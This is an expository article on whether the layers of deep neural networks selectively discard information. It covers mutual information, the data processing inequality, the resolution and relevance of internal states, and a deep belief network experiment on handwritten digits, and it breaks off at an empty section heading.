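# Whether the Layers of a Deep Network Selectively Discard Information, and What This Means for Classification Error and Generalisation

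## What a layer can keep and what it can lose

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might assign a digit from 0 to 9 to an image of a handwritten numeral. It computes the label in stages, called layers. Each layer consists of simple units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers the previous layer produced. A deep network has many layers. A difference between two images can affect the label only if it survives every layer. Researchers disagree about how much detail trained networks lose across their layers, and about whether this loss explains why the networks perform well on inputs outside their training data.

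### A classifier as a chain of maps

In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, signals travel in one direction only. The input X, say the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image, goes to the first layer, which turns it into a list of activations T1. This list is the layer's representation of the input. The second layer computes T2 from T1, the third computes T3 from T2, and the last step yields a label:

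X → T1 → T2 → … → TL → predicted label

Each unit in a typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Vicente (2019), in *The many faces of deep learning*, compares the process to origami on elastic material. The weighted sums stretch and squeeze the cloud of data points, and the nonlinear function bends it. A full fold puts points that were far apart on top of each other.

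It is often convenient to treat a whole representation as one discrete internal state, which two samples either share or do not. A layer merges two samples when their states differed in the previous layer but are the same in this one.

In supervised training, every sample comes with its correct label, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels. This pushes all images of a 7 towards the same output, so some merging by label is part of the task. Unsupervised training uses no labels and adjusts the weights to capture the statistics of the inputs. If a network trained this way merges images by label, the structure of the images must be responsible. Song, Marsili and Jo (2017), in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, trained a network without labels, one layer at a time, and used the labels only afterwards, to see which digits had ended up in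 the same state.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Training error is the fraction of training samples that the network labels wrongly. Test error is the same fraction for samples not used in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) formally defines it as R[f] − R_S[f], the expected error of the trained function f on new data minus its average error on the training sample S. Nobody can measure the expected error directly, so test error is used as an estimate.

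We can infer very little from a low training error about the gap between training and test error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and retrained the same architecture. Training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

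A network that fits random labels must carry enough detail about each photograph to separate it from similar photographs with different labels. Deep networks can fit random labels, so they can keep that much detail. This does not show whether they also keep it when the labels are real and much of the detail is unnecessary.

### Measuring information

Information theory supplies units for "how much detail". The entropy of a random quantity X measures the uncertainty about its value:

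H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates entropy with playing cards. The suit of a random card has four equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, derives the entropy formula by counting possible messages. A long message of N symbols, each with entropy H, can take roughly 2^(NH) forms, so reading it gives NH bits of information.

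Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If someone reveals that the card is red, it can still be a heart or a diamond, and 1 bit remains. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between suit and colour is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Between suit and face value it is zero, because knowing that a card is a nine does not help in guessing its suit. Mutual information is symmetric, so the suit gives as much information about the colour as the colour does about the suit.

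To apply this to a network, let X be a sample drawn at random from the training set, T its state in some layer, and Y its label. If the layer involves no randomness, the sample fixes the state, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) is simply the entropy of the states (Song and colleagues call this the resolution of the layer). Take eight different images, four of a 3 and four of an 8. Then H(X) is 3 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. A layer could group the images in several ways:

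| States in the layer | I(X;T) | I(Y;T) | Fewest errors possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, one per image | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 of 8 |
| Four pairs, each with a single label | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 of 8 |
| Four pairs, two of which hold a 3 and an 8 | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 2 of 8 |
| Two, one per label | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 of 8 |
| One for all images | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 of 8 |

The two groupings into pairs lose the same amount of information about the image. Only one causes errors, because it contains mixed states, meaning states shared by samples with different labels.

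### Why a later layer cannot restore what is gone

The errors in the table are final because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If T2 depends on X only through T1, then

I(X;T2) ≤ I(X;T1)

Chodrow's proof takes a few lines. The information that T1 and T2 jointly carry about X splits up in two ways, depending on which of them one learns first:

I(X;T1) + I(X;T2|T1) = I(X;T2) + I(X;T1|T2)

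The term I(X;T2|T1) is the information T2 adds about X when T1 is already known. It is zero because the network computes T2 from T1. This leaves I(X;T1) = I(X;T2) + I(X;T1|T2), and since the last term cannot be negative, T2 cannot contain more information about X than T1 does. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that adding randomness to the processing does not increase this information either.

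The same holds for information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, writes out the whole chain:

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T1) ≥ I(Y;T2) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; predicted label)

If a 3 and an 8 have the same T1, every later layer receives identical numbers for both and must return the same output. Adding layers or training the later ones better cannot change that. The argument assumes that later layers receive information about the input only through T1. In architectures with skip connections, which carry an earlier layer's activations past the next layers, the inequality applies to everything carried forward, taken together.

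The pixels already hold at least as much information about the label as any layer does. According to Vicente, layers are useful because they make the relevant information explicit, putting it into a form that the last layer can read off with a weighted sum. Mutual information does not measure this change. As Shwartz-Ziv notes, it stays the same under any invertible transformation, so a well-organised representation and a scrambled one can have the same value of I(Y;T).

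### Three meanings of "discarding"

When people say that a layer discards information, they may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

In the strictest sense, a layer loses information when it gives two inputs exactly the same state. This can happen with ReLU units, because any two images for which every weighted sum is negative both produce a row of zeros. Vicente likens such a layer to addition, where the result 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 2 and 5. Units that are either on or off can also make inputs share a state, simply because there are fewer possible states than inputs. The last layer in Song and colleagues' network had five such units, and therefore at most 2⁵ = 32 states for 60,000 images.

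Vicente also counts any reduction in the number of units as a loss. This is right for a weighted sum over all possible inputs, but not necessarily for a finite set of samples and real-valued activations. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that if the nonlinear function always rises, as the S-shaped tanh does, almost every choice of weights gives each sample in a finite dataset its own state, even where deeper layers have fewer units. The activations can encode the differences in arbitrarily fine decimal places, so I(X;T) equals H(X) in every layer throughout training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to the "leaky" ReLU, which replaces the flat part of ReLU with a gentle slope. The result does not carry over to ordinary ReLU or on/off units.

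A looser meaning is that two states differ, but by so little that noise or rounding hides the difference. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single tanh unit. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, the input 3 has the other, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to the output. With a weight of 1 and a bias of 0, the outputs are about −0.995, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.995. These are much further apart than the noise, so the noisy output carries almost the full 2 bits of information about the input. With a weight of 5 and a bias of −10, the three inputs with the same label all produce outputs within 0.0001 of −1, and the fourth produces an output close to +1. The noise hides the differences among the three, leaving about 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the label. Without noise, the four outputs would still be distinct and the mutual information would still be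 2 bits. Rounding can also make nearly equal outputs exactly equal. A computer that stores about seven significant digits records −1 as the output for both −3 and −1.

The amount of information lost in this looser sense depends on how finely the activations are measured. Researchers often estimate I(X;T) by sorting activations into bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues did this for a small tanh network with 4,096 possible inputs, the estimate changed with bin width and approached a constant 12 bits as the bins narrowed. The fine detail may still be useless for classification. On handwritten digits, networks trained with internal noise of 0.1 made an average of 51 validation errors, compared with 50 for networks without noise. At a noise level of 0.5, the average was about 2,200 errors.

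Information can also be called discarded when a difference between inputs survives in a layer, well above any noise, but the following layers do not use it. A unit might respond to the slant of the handwriting while all the weights leading out of it are zero. The slant is still present in the representation, and a second classifier attached to that layer could detect it, but it has no effect on the predicted label. Vicente gives the example of a system that recognises a person regardless of distance, lighting or hairstyle. If the next layer does not use the slant, inputs that differ only in slant are merged from that layer on. The output can therefore discard slant even though the preceding layer still contains it.

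### What "selectively" adds

The claim that layers discard information selectively means that they lose detail irrelevant to the label and keep what bears on it. Merely losing information is not enough, since a layer that gives every input the same state loses all of it. In statistics, a representation T is sufficient for the label if I(Y;T) = I(X;Y), meaning that T keeps all the information the input has about the label. A plain copy of the input satisfies this trivially. A minimal sufficient representation is one that can be computed from every other sufficient one, so it is the coarsest grouping of inputs that keeps all the information about the label. In the example with eight images, it is the row with two states, one per label. For most real data no exact solution of this kind exists, and the information bottleneck, a theory discussed later, replaces the requirement of exact sufficiency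 with a trade-off between I(X;T) and I(Y;T).

Perfect selectivity on the training set is not enough for generalisation, however, because a network that has fitted random labels also sorts its training images by label without error. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks' predictions became almost identical on the training images. On unseen images, their predictions grew more confident but also further apart, and accuracy stayed near chance. When trained on the true labels, the 20 networks differed little on either set. Networks can therefore sort the training images in the same way and still treat new ones very differently. Any benefit from selectivity must depend on which details a network's layers drop and whether they also drop them for unseen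 images.

Two separate questions remain. The first is whether the layers of trained networks discard detail selectively and, if so, in which of the three senses and at what depth. The second is whether discarding detail this way lowers the error on new data or only tends to occur alongside whatever does lower it.

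## Counting internal states: the trade-off between separate and shared states

One way to measure how much a layer merges samples is to pass the whole training set through it and count how many samples end up in each internal state. Song and colleagues based their analysis on these counts, which require neither labels nor a model of where the images come from.

Suppose there are M samples. Let k_s be the number of samples in state s, or the size of the state, and let m_k be the number of states of size k. Each sample has exactly one state, so we can add up the samples state by state or size by size:

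Σ_s k_s = Σ_k k·m_k = M

*Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a histogram in which 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve are sorted into five bins, which receive 2, 26, 49, 23 and 0 numbers. Each bin is a state, and its size is how many numbers it holds. The four occupied bins have different sizes, so m_2, m_23, m_26 and m_49 all equal 1. With 400 narrow bins, most of the occupied states had size 1.

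### Resolution

In terms of the counts, the resolution of a layer (the entropy of its states) is

H[s] = −Σ_s (k_s/M) log₂(k_s/M)

Specifying state s takes −log₂(k_s/M) bits. A state that holds half the samples takes 1 bit, and a state that holds one sample in eight takes 3 bits. Resolution is the average number of bits per sample.

As the previous section noted, resolution equals the mutual information between the layer and its input if the layer involves no randomness. For M different samples, this means

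I(X;S) = log₂ M − Σ_s (k_s/M) log₂ k_s = H[s]

Here log₂ k_s is the uncertainty that remains about which of the k_s samples in the state was the input. The networks that Song and colleagues used are not deterministic by default, because their units switch on at random, with a probability that depends on the input. To get one state per image, they set a unit to 1 if its probability of switching on was above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. This rounding changed little in trained networks, because most probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. In untrained networks many probabilities were near 0.5, and the rounding sometimes altered the statistics.

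For M samples, resolution ranges from 0 when all samples share one state to log₂ M when each has its own, which is about 15.9 bits for 60,000 samples. If there are ten equally common classes and a layer merges each class into one state without mixing them, every state holds 6,000 samples. The layer then no longer distinguishes samples within a class, so the resolution falls by about 12.6 bits to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports almost exactly this value, 3.319 bits, for the entropy of a hidden layer in a trained ten-class network. This value alone does not show that the layer's states match the classes, because ten equally large groups of randomly mixed digits would have practically the same entropy.

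Cubero, Jo and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations*, treat resolution as the number of bits per data point needed to describe the sample at hand, not as an estimate of the entropy of the underlying process. A layer that could tell a billion images apart would still have a resolution of at most 15.9 bits on a sample of 60,000 of them.

### Relevance

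The second measure concerns the sizes of the states. The fraction of samples in states of size k is k·m_k/M, and the relevance is the entropy of these fractions:

H[k] = −Σ_k (k·m_k/M) log₂(k·m_k/M)

If we pick a sample at random and count the samples in its state, including itself, relevance measures how uncertain that count is. Relevance is zero when every sample has its own state, because the count is always 1, and when all M samples share one state, because the count is always M. It is high when the samples are spread over states of many different sizes. In the histogram with five bins, each bin has a different size, so relevance equals resolution, at about 1.61 bits.

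The name "relevance" needs some justification, because the formula contains nothing about what the samples are relevant to. Cubero and colleagues start from the position of someone who has only the counts and no other knowledge. For this person, two states of the same size are interchangeable. As an illustration, they take the words "horse", "coyote", "house" and "castle". We can sort them by meaning, into animals and buildings, or by length, into words of five and six letters. Both schemes produce two groups of two, and nothing in the group sizes favours one scheme over the other. Two groups of different sizes, on the other hand, differ in a way that comes from the data. Cubero and colleagues therefore split the resolution into two parts:

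H[s] = H[k] + H[s|k], where H[s|k] = Σ_k (k·m_k/M) log₂ m_k

We can specify a sample's state by first giving the state's size, k, which takes H[k] bits on average, and then identifying the state among the m_k states of that size. Cubero and colleagues count the bits used in the second step as noise. In their account, each sample can contribute at most H[k] bits to an estimate of the process that generated the data.

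The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that we have only the counts. Marsili and Roudi (2022), in *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, point out that when the states are protein sequences, for example, the distance between two sequences is also useful information. The same is true of a layer's on/off codes, the strings of zeros and ones that record which units are active. Two codes of 500 digits that differ in one place probably belong to similar images, but if we use only the counts, we treat them as unrelated states.

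Marsili and Roudi trace the quantity H[k] back to work on language by Balasubrahmanyan and Naranan, who called it "degenerate entropy". Suppose we shuffle a text by exchanging only words that occur equally often. The text cannot change if every word has a different frequency, but if every word occurs once, any word can go anywhere and the meaning is lost. The average of log₂ m_k measures how freely words can be exchanged, so a text with little noise in this sense keeps its meaning better when shuffled.

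There is a slip to watch for in Song and colleagues' version of the formula. They write the relevance as

H[k] = log M − ⟨S⟩

where ⟨S⟩ is the average noise, and they describe S as the logarithm of the number of *states* with a given cost. Under that description the equation is wrong. Take eight samples in two states of four. Two states have the same size, so S would be log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the relevance would be 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The definition of H[k] gives zero, because all eight samples are in states of the same size. The equation is right if S counts the *samples* in states of that size, k·m_k. Then S is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 3 − 3 = 0. If we prefer to count states, we must subtract from the resolution instead of from log M:

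H[k] = H[s] − ⟨log₂ m_k⟩

In the example this is 1 − 1 = 0. The slip does not affect the main argument, because fixing the resolution also fixes the average of log₂ k. The two versions of the noise then differ only by a constant, so the same groupings minimise both.

### The price of a bit

Song and colleagues conjecture that good representations have the highest possible relevance for their resolution. To see what such a representation would look like, write q_k = k·m_k/M for the fraction of samples in states of size k. In terms of these fractions,

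H[k] = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

H[s] = log M − Σ_k q_k log k

We want to make H[k] as large as possible while the fractions add up to 1 and H[s] has a fixed value R. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a problem without constraints, by adding each constraint to the formula with an unknown coefficient:

F = H[k] + β(H[s] − R) + λ(Σ_k q_k − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of F with respect to every q_k is zero, so

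−log q_k − β log k + constant = 0

It follows that q_k is proportional to k^(−β). The number of states of size k is M·q_k/k, which gives

m_k ∝ k^(−β−1)

This is a power law. With β = 1, for example, 3,600 states of size 1 would go with 900 states of size 2, 400 of size 3, 36 of size 10 and one of size 60. Above size 60, the formula gives a fraction of a state, which cannot exist. The derivation treats m_k as continuous, and Cubero and colleagues limit the result to the "under-sampling regime", where there are many states and most hold few samples. Marsili and Roudi list several other mechanisms that produce power laws, such as growth by random multiplication, so a power law in a layer's state sizes fits the conjecture but does not establish it. Comparing the layer's relevance with the maximum for its resolution is a more direct test.

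The coefficient β has a simple meaning. Suppose we move slightly along the curve of best groupings by transferring a few samples to states of other sizes. The terms −log q_k and β log k differ only by a constant on this curve, so the changes in the two entropies are proportional:

dH[k] = −β·dH[s]

If a layer gives up a small amount of resolution, it gains β times that amount of relevance. Losing 0.1 bits of resolution adds about 0.2 bits of relevance at β = 2 and 0.05 bits at β = 0.5. β is large when nearly every sample has its own state, because a little merging creates many new differences in size between states. It falls as merging continues and reaches zero where relevance is highest. Lakhal and colleagues note that m_k is proportional to 1/k at this point. Further merging lowers both resolution and relevance.

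By the same relation, the sum H[s] + H[k] changes by (1 − β)·dH[s] along the curve. Giving up resolution therefore raises the sum while β is above 1, because each bit lost adds more than one bit of relevance, and lowers it once β is below 1. The sum is largest at β = 1, where m_k is proportional to 1/k².

This distribution is called Zipf's law, after the linguist who observed it in word frequencies. The usual statement is that the r-th most common word in a text occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. The two statements agree because the rank of a word that occurs k times is the number of words that occur at least k times. If m_k falls as 1/k², this number falls as 1/k, so frequency and rank are inversely proportional. For a layer of a network, Zipf's law means that samples are spread roughly evenly over successive doublings of state size, so about as many samples are in states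 of size 8 to 15 as in states of size 16 to 31.

Marsili and Roudi call β = 1 the boundary between lossless and lossy compression. Here, a "lossless" layer is supposed to have kept everything useful about the process that generated the data, assuming that relevance measures this. It has still merged many samples, which no later layer can separate. Trading resolution for relevance one to one is also a choice. Relevance is already part of resolution, so the sum H[s] + H[k] equals 2H[k] + H[s|k], which counts each relevant bit twice and each noisy bit once. With a different weighting, a different layer would be best. Song and colleagues offer a way to test their choice, predicting that the layer closest to β = 1 will be the best at generating new digits. Their measured curves come from the experiment described in the next section.

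### Eight samples, with labels

So far the labels have played no part. To bring them in, Song and colleagues look at the commonest label in each state and count the samples that have a different one. Divided by M, this count is the majority-label error:

error = 1 − (1/M) Σ_s (number of samples in s with its commonest label)

It is the lowest error that any classifier could reach on these samples from the layer's states alone. A related measure is the conditional entropy of the label given the state, H(Y|S).

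The table shows five ways a layer could group eight different samples, four with label A and four with label B.

| States in the layer | H[s] | H[k] | H(Y\|S) | Majority-label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states of one sample each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Groups of 3 A and 1 A, and of 2 B, 1 B and 1 B | 2.16 | 1.56 | 0 | 0% |
| Two groups: 4 A, and 4 B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Two groups: 3 A with 1 B, and 1 A with 3 B | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 25% |
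| One group of all eight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

In the grouping with five states, three samples are alone, two form a pair and the other three form a group. The relevance is the entropy of the fractions 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8, which is 1.56 bits. No grouping of eight samples has a higher relevance, because four different group sizes would require at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 samples, and eight samples cannot be divided more evenly among three sizes.

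A classifier aims to put all the A samples in one state and all the B samples in another, and this grouping has zero relevance. The same is true of larger examples, such as ten pure states of 6,000 samples each. Marsili and Roudi discuss a standard clustering exercise in which an algorithm has to sort 150 iris flowers by their measurements. The correct answer, which groups the flowers into three species of 50 each, also has zero relevance.

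The zero relevance also depends on the ten classes being exactly equal in size. If their sizes all differed, even by one sample, a state's size would identify it, and relevance would jump from 0 to about 3.3 bits, the same as the resolution. This would happen even though nothing important about the layer had changed. Marsili and Roudi acknowledge that relevance is not very informative when there are only a few large states, since it then usually has to be close to the resolution. It is more useful for layers with many small states, where a difference of one sample rarely matters so much.

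Groupings with the same resolution and relevance can also have different errors. The two groups of four have a resolution of 1 bit and a relevance of 0 whether they are pure or split 3 to 1, but the error is 0% when they are pure and 25% when they are split. High relevance doesn't guarantee a low error either. Suppose the group sizes are still 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, but the largest group has two A samples and one B, and the pair has one of each. Resolution and relevance are still 2.16 and 1.56 bits, but the error is now 25%.

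To tell such layers apart, we need to use the labels, by measuring H(Y|S), the majority-label error or both. The two measures are zero in the same cases, when every state is pure, but otherwise they can disagree. The previous section's grouping into two pure and two mixed pairs has the same 25% error as the two groups split 3 to 1, but its H(Y|S) is lower, at 0.5 bits rather than 0.81. With the pairs, half the samples have a certain label and the other half are equally likely to have either label, while in the split groups every sample's label is somewhat uncertain.

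Evidence from clustering suggests that relevance can still be a rough guide under some conditions when no labels are available. Marsili and Roudi describe a study by Sikdar and colleagues, who compared clustering algorithms on many datasets and set the number of clusters equal to the true number of classes. Resolution, not relevance, best predicted agreement with the true classes. These datasets had few classes, so relevance had little chance to improve the prediction. Marsili and Roudi then compared ten algorithms on the daily returns of 4,000 stocks from the New York market. When the number of clusters was large, the sum of resolution and relevance, H[s] + H[k], predicted agreement with the known classification better than resolution alone. This result comes from one dataset and concerns the choice between clustering algorithms, not the layers of a network.

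### Why zero error can mean nothing

The 0% error in the first row of the table gives no information about the layer, because when every sample has its own state, every state is pure however we assign the labels. If we shuffled the labels of 60,000 images at random, a layer that keeps all the images separate would still have zero error.

Now suppose a new image arrives and produces a state that no training sample had. The state has no majority label, so the counts give no reason to choose one class over another. Marsili and Roudi reach a similar conclusion in a more general way. They derive an approximate upper limit on the number of parameters r that anyone can estimate from M samples without prior knowledge:

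r ≤ 2M·H[k] / log M

For a record of 895 votes in the US Supreme Court, the limit is 626 parameters, far more than the 45 in a model of how pairs of judges influence each other. If every sample has its own state, H[k] and the limit are both zero, which leaves only a model in which all states are equally likely.

The words "without prior knowledge" matter again, because networks can classify new images from pixels even though the pixels of 60,000 different images are themselves 60,000 different states. They can do this because similar images tend to have similar pixels, and a later layer can use similarity between codes in the same way. Zero majority-label error in a layer that gives every image its own state therefore shows only that the layer has not yet discarded any information the labels depend on.

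Even when samples share states, the majority-label error can be misleadingly low if the states are small, because the most common label in a small group owes part of its majority to chance. Suppose we assign ten equally common labels at random. If every state is very large, the majority-label error is close to 90%. If every state holds two samples, their labels differ nine times out of ten, and one of the two is then misclassified, so the error is only 45%. This makes it hard to compare layers with different resolutions by this error alone. A fairer test would apply the majority labels from the training samples to new samples, and count how many new samples fall in states that never occurred in training.

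### A lower bound on what the states reveal

Relevance does not depend on the labels and can be zero for a perfect classifier, so it is not obvious why good networks should have a lot of it. *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* (Duranthon, Marsili and Xie, 2019) gave an argument for this that Song and colleagues did not yet have. The argument uses a trained machine's own probabilities p(s) for its internal states instead of counts in a sample. Relevance is now H[E], the entropy of E = −log p(s), and it is high when the probabilities of the states vary a great deal.

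The argument first assumes that the data vary along a limited number of hidden features, and that the machine has captured them. Images of handwritten digits, for instance, have 784 pixels, but by one estimate they vary in only about 13 independent ways. Each state s then has some value φ(s) of the extracted features. The second assumption is that these features account for everything systematic in p(s), so states with the same feature values differ only in irrelevant details and have the same probability.

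If so, the features determine the probability of a state, and with it the cost. The dependence runs in a chain, s → φ → E, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(s;φ) ≥ I(s;E) = H[E]

The final equality holds because each state has exactly one value of E. The states must therefore carry at least H[E] bits of information about the extracted features. A machine whose states have many different probabilities must have extracted features that vary at least as much.

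Labels cannot replace features in this inequality. If the eight samples are in groups of 3 A, 1 A, 2 B, 1 B and 1 B, and the fractions are treated as probabilities, the relevance is 1.56 bits. The label has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the states cannot contain 1.56 bits of information about it. The label fails the second assumption because the two A states have different probabilities, 3/8 and 1/8. Features that satisfy this assumption must at least distinguish common states from rare ones, and they may have more to do with whether a digit is neatly written than with which digit it is. Duranthon and colleagues note that the features need not correspond to patterns that are meaningful to people.

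The bound also works in only one direction. Ten equally likely states, one per class, have H[E] = 0 but still carry 3.3 bits about the class. Duranthon and colleagues accept that efficient machines with low relevance may exist and that nothing guarantees that the two sides of the inequality are close. The bound is useless in their example of a Gaussian learning machine, where all variables follow bell curves. Training adjusts the means and correlations, but the distribution of the costs keeps the same shape whatever the data are, so the machine learns something without any change in its relevance.

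The argument is also hard to apply to a real layer, because H[E] depends on the machine's full distribution, which is usually too large to compute. Duranthon and colleagues estimate H[E] from a sample as H[k] + H[s], at whatever precision the sample allows. This sum cannot serve as the number of bits in the inequality. E is a function of the state, so H[E] cannot exceed H[s], but the sum is never smaller than H[s]. For the five groups above, the sum is 3.72 bits and H[s] is 2.16 bits. Marsili and Roudi say the estimate is not quantitatively accurate, and they use it only to check how close a machine comes to the maximum for the given sample size.

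Duranthon and colleagues also tested the idea on models small enough to calculate exactly. Each model had five two-valued hidden units, and the models fell into seven groups according to which pairs of units pushed each other towards equal or opposite values. The researchers fitted all the models to the Supreme Court votes and to patches of 3 by 3 pixels from handwritten digits. Over a wide range of resolutions, including that of the best overall fit, the group with the highest relevance gave the data the highest probability. This supports using relevance as a guide to how well a model reproduces its data. The test did not use labels, so it does not show whether layers with high relevance also keep the data's classes apart.

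## The deep belief network experiment: shallow layers that separate everything, deep layers that confuse classes

Two predictions follow from the conjecture that good representations have the highest possible relevance for their resolution. Every layer of a well-trained network should come close to that maximum, and the layer with β nearest to 1 should be best at generating new examples of the data. Song and colleagues tested both predictions on a deep belief network, a network that learns the statistics of images without labels.

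### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A deep belief network is a stack of simpler machines called restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h, which are either on (1) or off (0). Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within a layer. Each combination of visible and hidden values has an energy:

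E(v,h) = −Σ_ij v_i W_ij h_j − Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j b_j h_j

Training adjusts the weights W and the biases a and b. The probability of a combination is e^(−E)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lower-energy combinations are therefore more likely, and a positive weight between two units makes them more likely to be on together.

Because the hidden units do not connect to each other, each one responds to an image independently of the rest:

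P(h_j = 1 | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_j − Σ_i W_ij v_i))

The unit switches on with a probability of 0.88 if the bias and the weighted sum add up to 2, and 0.5 if they add up to 0. Song and colleagues' rounding at 0.5 is therefore the same as checking whether the total is positive. A similar formula gives the visible units from the hidden ones, so an RBM can also run downwards and turn a hidden state into an image.

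The aim of training is to make the training images as probable as possible. Each step changes a weight in proportion to

⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model

The first average measures how often the two units are on together when the visible units hold training images, and the second measures how often this happens when the machine produces its own patterns. The weights stop changing when the two averages are equal.

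Computing the second average exactly would require a sum over every possible state of the machine, and 500 hidden units alone have 2⁵⁰⁰ states. The usual shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from a training image, updates the hidden and visible units in turn a few times, and uses the resulting pattern as a sample from the model. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020) point out in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* that this performs well in practice but does not follow the gradient of any function, and that it is difficult to say when and why it works. Song and colleagues used a variant that continues from the patterns the machine last produced instead of restarting from the training images for each batch, which makes the samples less biased towards the data.

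To build a deep network, one trains the first RBM on the pixels, then uses its hidden states for all the images as the data for a second RBM. The third learns from the hidden states of the second, and so on. Hinton and colleagues published this procedure in 2006. Each layer learns only to reproduce the states of the layer below, so neither the labels nor the layers above influence what information it keeps.

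### The ten layers

Song and colleagues trained the network on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST. The network had an input layer of 784 pixels and ten hidden layers of 500, 250, 120, 60, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units. They trained it for 200 epochs, with batches of 100 images, and averaged their results over twelve runs. An epoch usually means one pass through the whole training set, but they define it as the parameter update for one batch. Taken literally, that definition would mean that each layer was trained on at most 20,000 images.

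After training, they passed every image up through the network, rounded the units' values and counted how many images shared each state. As expected in a narrowing network, resolution fell with every layer. Relevance rose up to the eighth layer and then fell. Up to the sixth layer, it was almost at the theoretical maximum for each layer's resolution. In every layer, the number of states shared by a given number of images followed a power law, and β decreased with depth.

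| Layer | Units | Possible states | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 500, 250, 120 | more than 10³⁶ in each | Nearly every image has its own state |
| 6 | 25 | about 33.6 million | β close to 1; highest H[s] + H[k]; low majority-label error |
| 8 | 15 | 32,768 | Highest relevance |
| 10 | 5 | 32 | Different digits share states; large majority-label error |

According to Song and colleagues, the first three layers cannot extract significant structure because they keep nearly all the images separate. These layers' very low majority-label error means little for the same reason.

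The tenth layer merges images, but it often merges images of different digits, probably because training did not reward keeping the digits apart. A shortage of states does not explain the merging, since the layer has 32 and needs only ten to give each digit its own. Two images of different digits with a similar slant and thickness may be closer to each other, in the statistics the RBMs learn, than two differently written images of the same digit.

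### Generation ability

To test how well each layer could generate digits, Song and colleagues started from 60,000 random states of the layer. They ran the RBM formed by this layer and the one below it up and down 10,000 times, until its states settled into the distribution it had learned, and then passed the resulting states down to the pixels. This is the standard way to sample from a deep belief network, and *Deep Learning the Ising Model Near Criticality* (2017) describes the same steps for a network's two deepest layers. Sampling from the sixth layer is therefore equivalent to removing the four layers above it and sampling from the rest as a complete network.

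The second layer produced varied digits, some of them odd-looking, while the tenth produced stereotyped ones. Marsili and Roudi compare the tenth layer's behaviour to mode collapse, a failure in which an image generator produces only a few of the kinds of image it was trained on.

To put a number on these differences, Song and colleagues used a separate classifier, with an error rate of 1.6%, to label the generated images. They then compared Q, the label frequencies of the generated images, with P, those of the training images:

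generation ability = 1 / D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(label) log [P(label)/Q(label)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose each digit makes up 10% of the training images. If two digits each make up 20% of the generated images and the other eight 7.5% each, D is about 0.13 bits and the generation ability is about 7.6. If the two digits each make up 11% and the other eight 9.75% each, the generation ability is about 580. If one digit never appears, D is infinite and the generation ability is zero.

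The sixth layer had the highest generation ability, as predicted. Shallow layers generated varied images but did worse because their label frequencies were far from those of the training data. The tenth layer's frequencies also differed from the training data's.

This measure has little to do with generalisation in the sense of accuracy on new images. Song and colleagues use "generalisation ability", which they say is best where β is 1, to mean the network's ability to generate data. They did not test whether the sixth layer's states could be used to classify digits that were not in the training set. Generation ability also ignores the quality and variety of the images within each class. A machine that stored one training image of each digit and reproduced all ten equally often would have an infinite generation ability. The classifier also has to label every image, even one that does not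 look like any digit. Song and colleagues compared label frequencies to avoid an arbitrary measure of how similar two images are, but as a result the best layer by their measure is only the one with the best balance of digits.

### What the controls rule out

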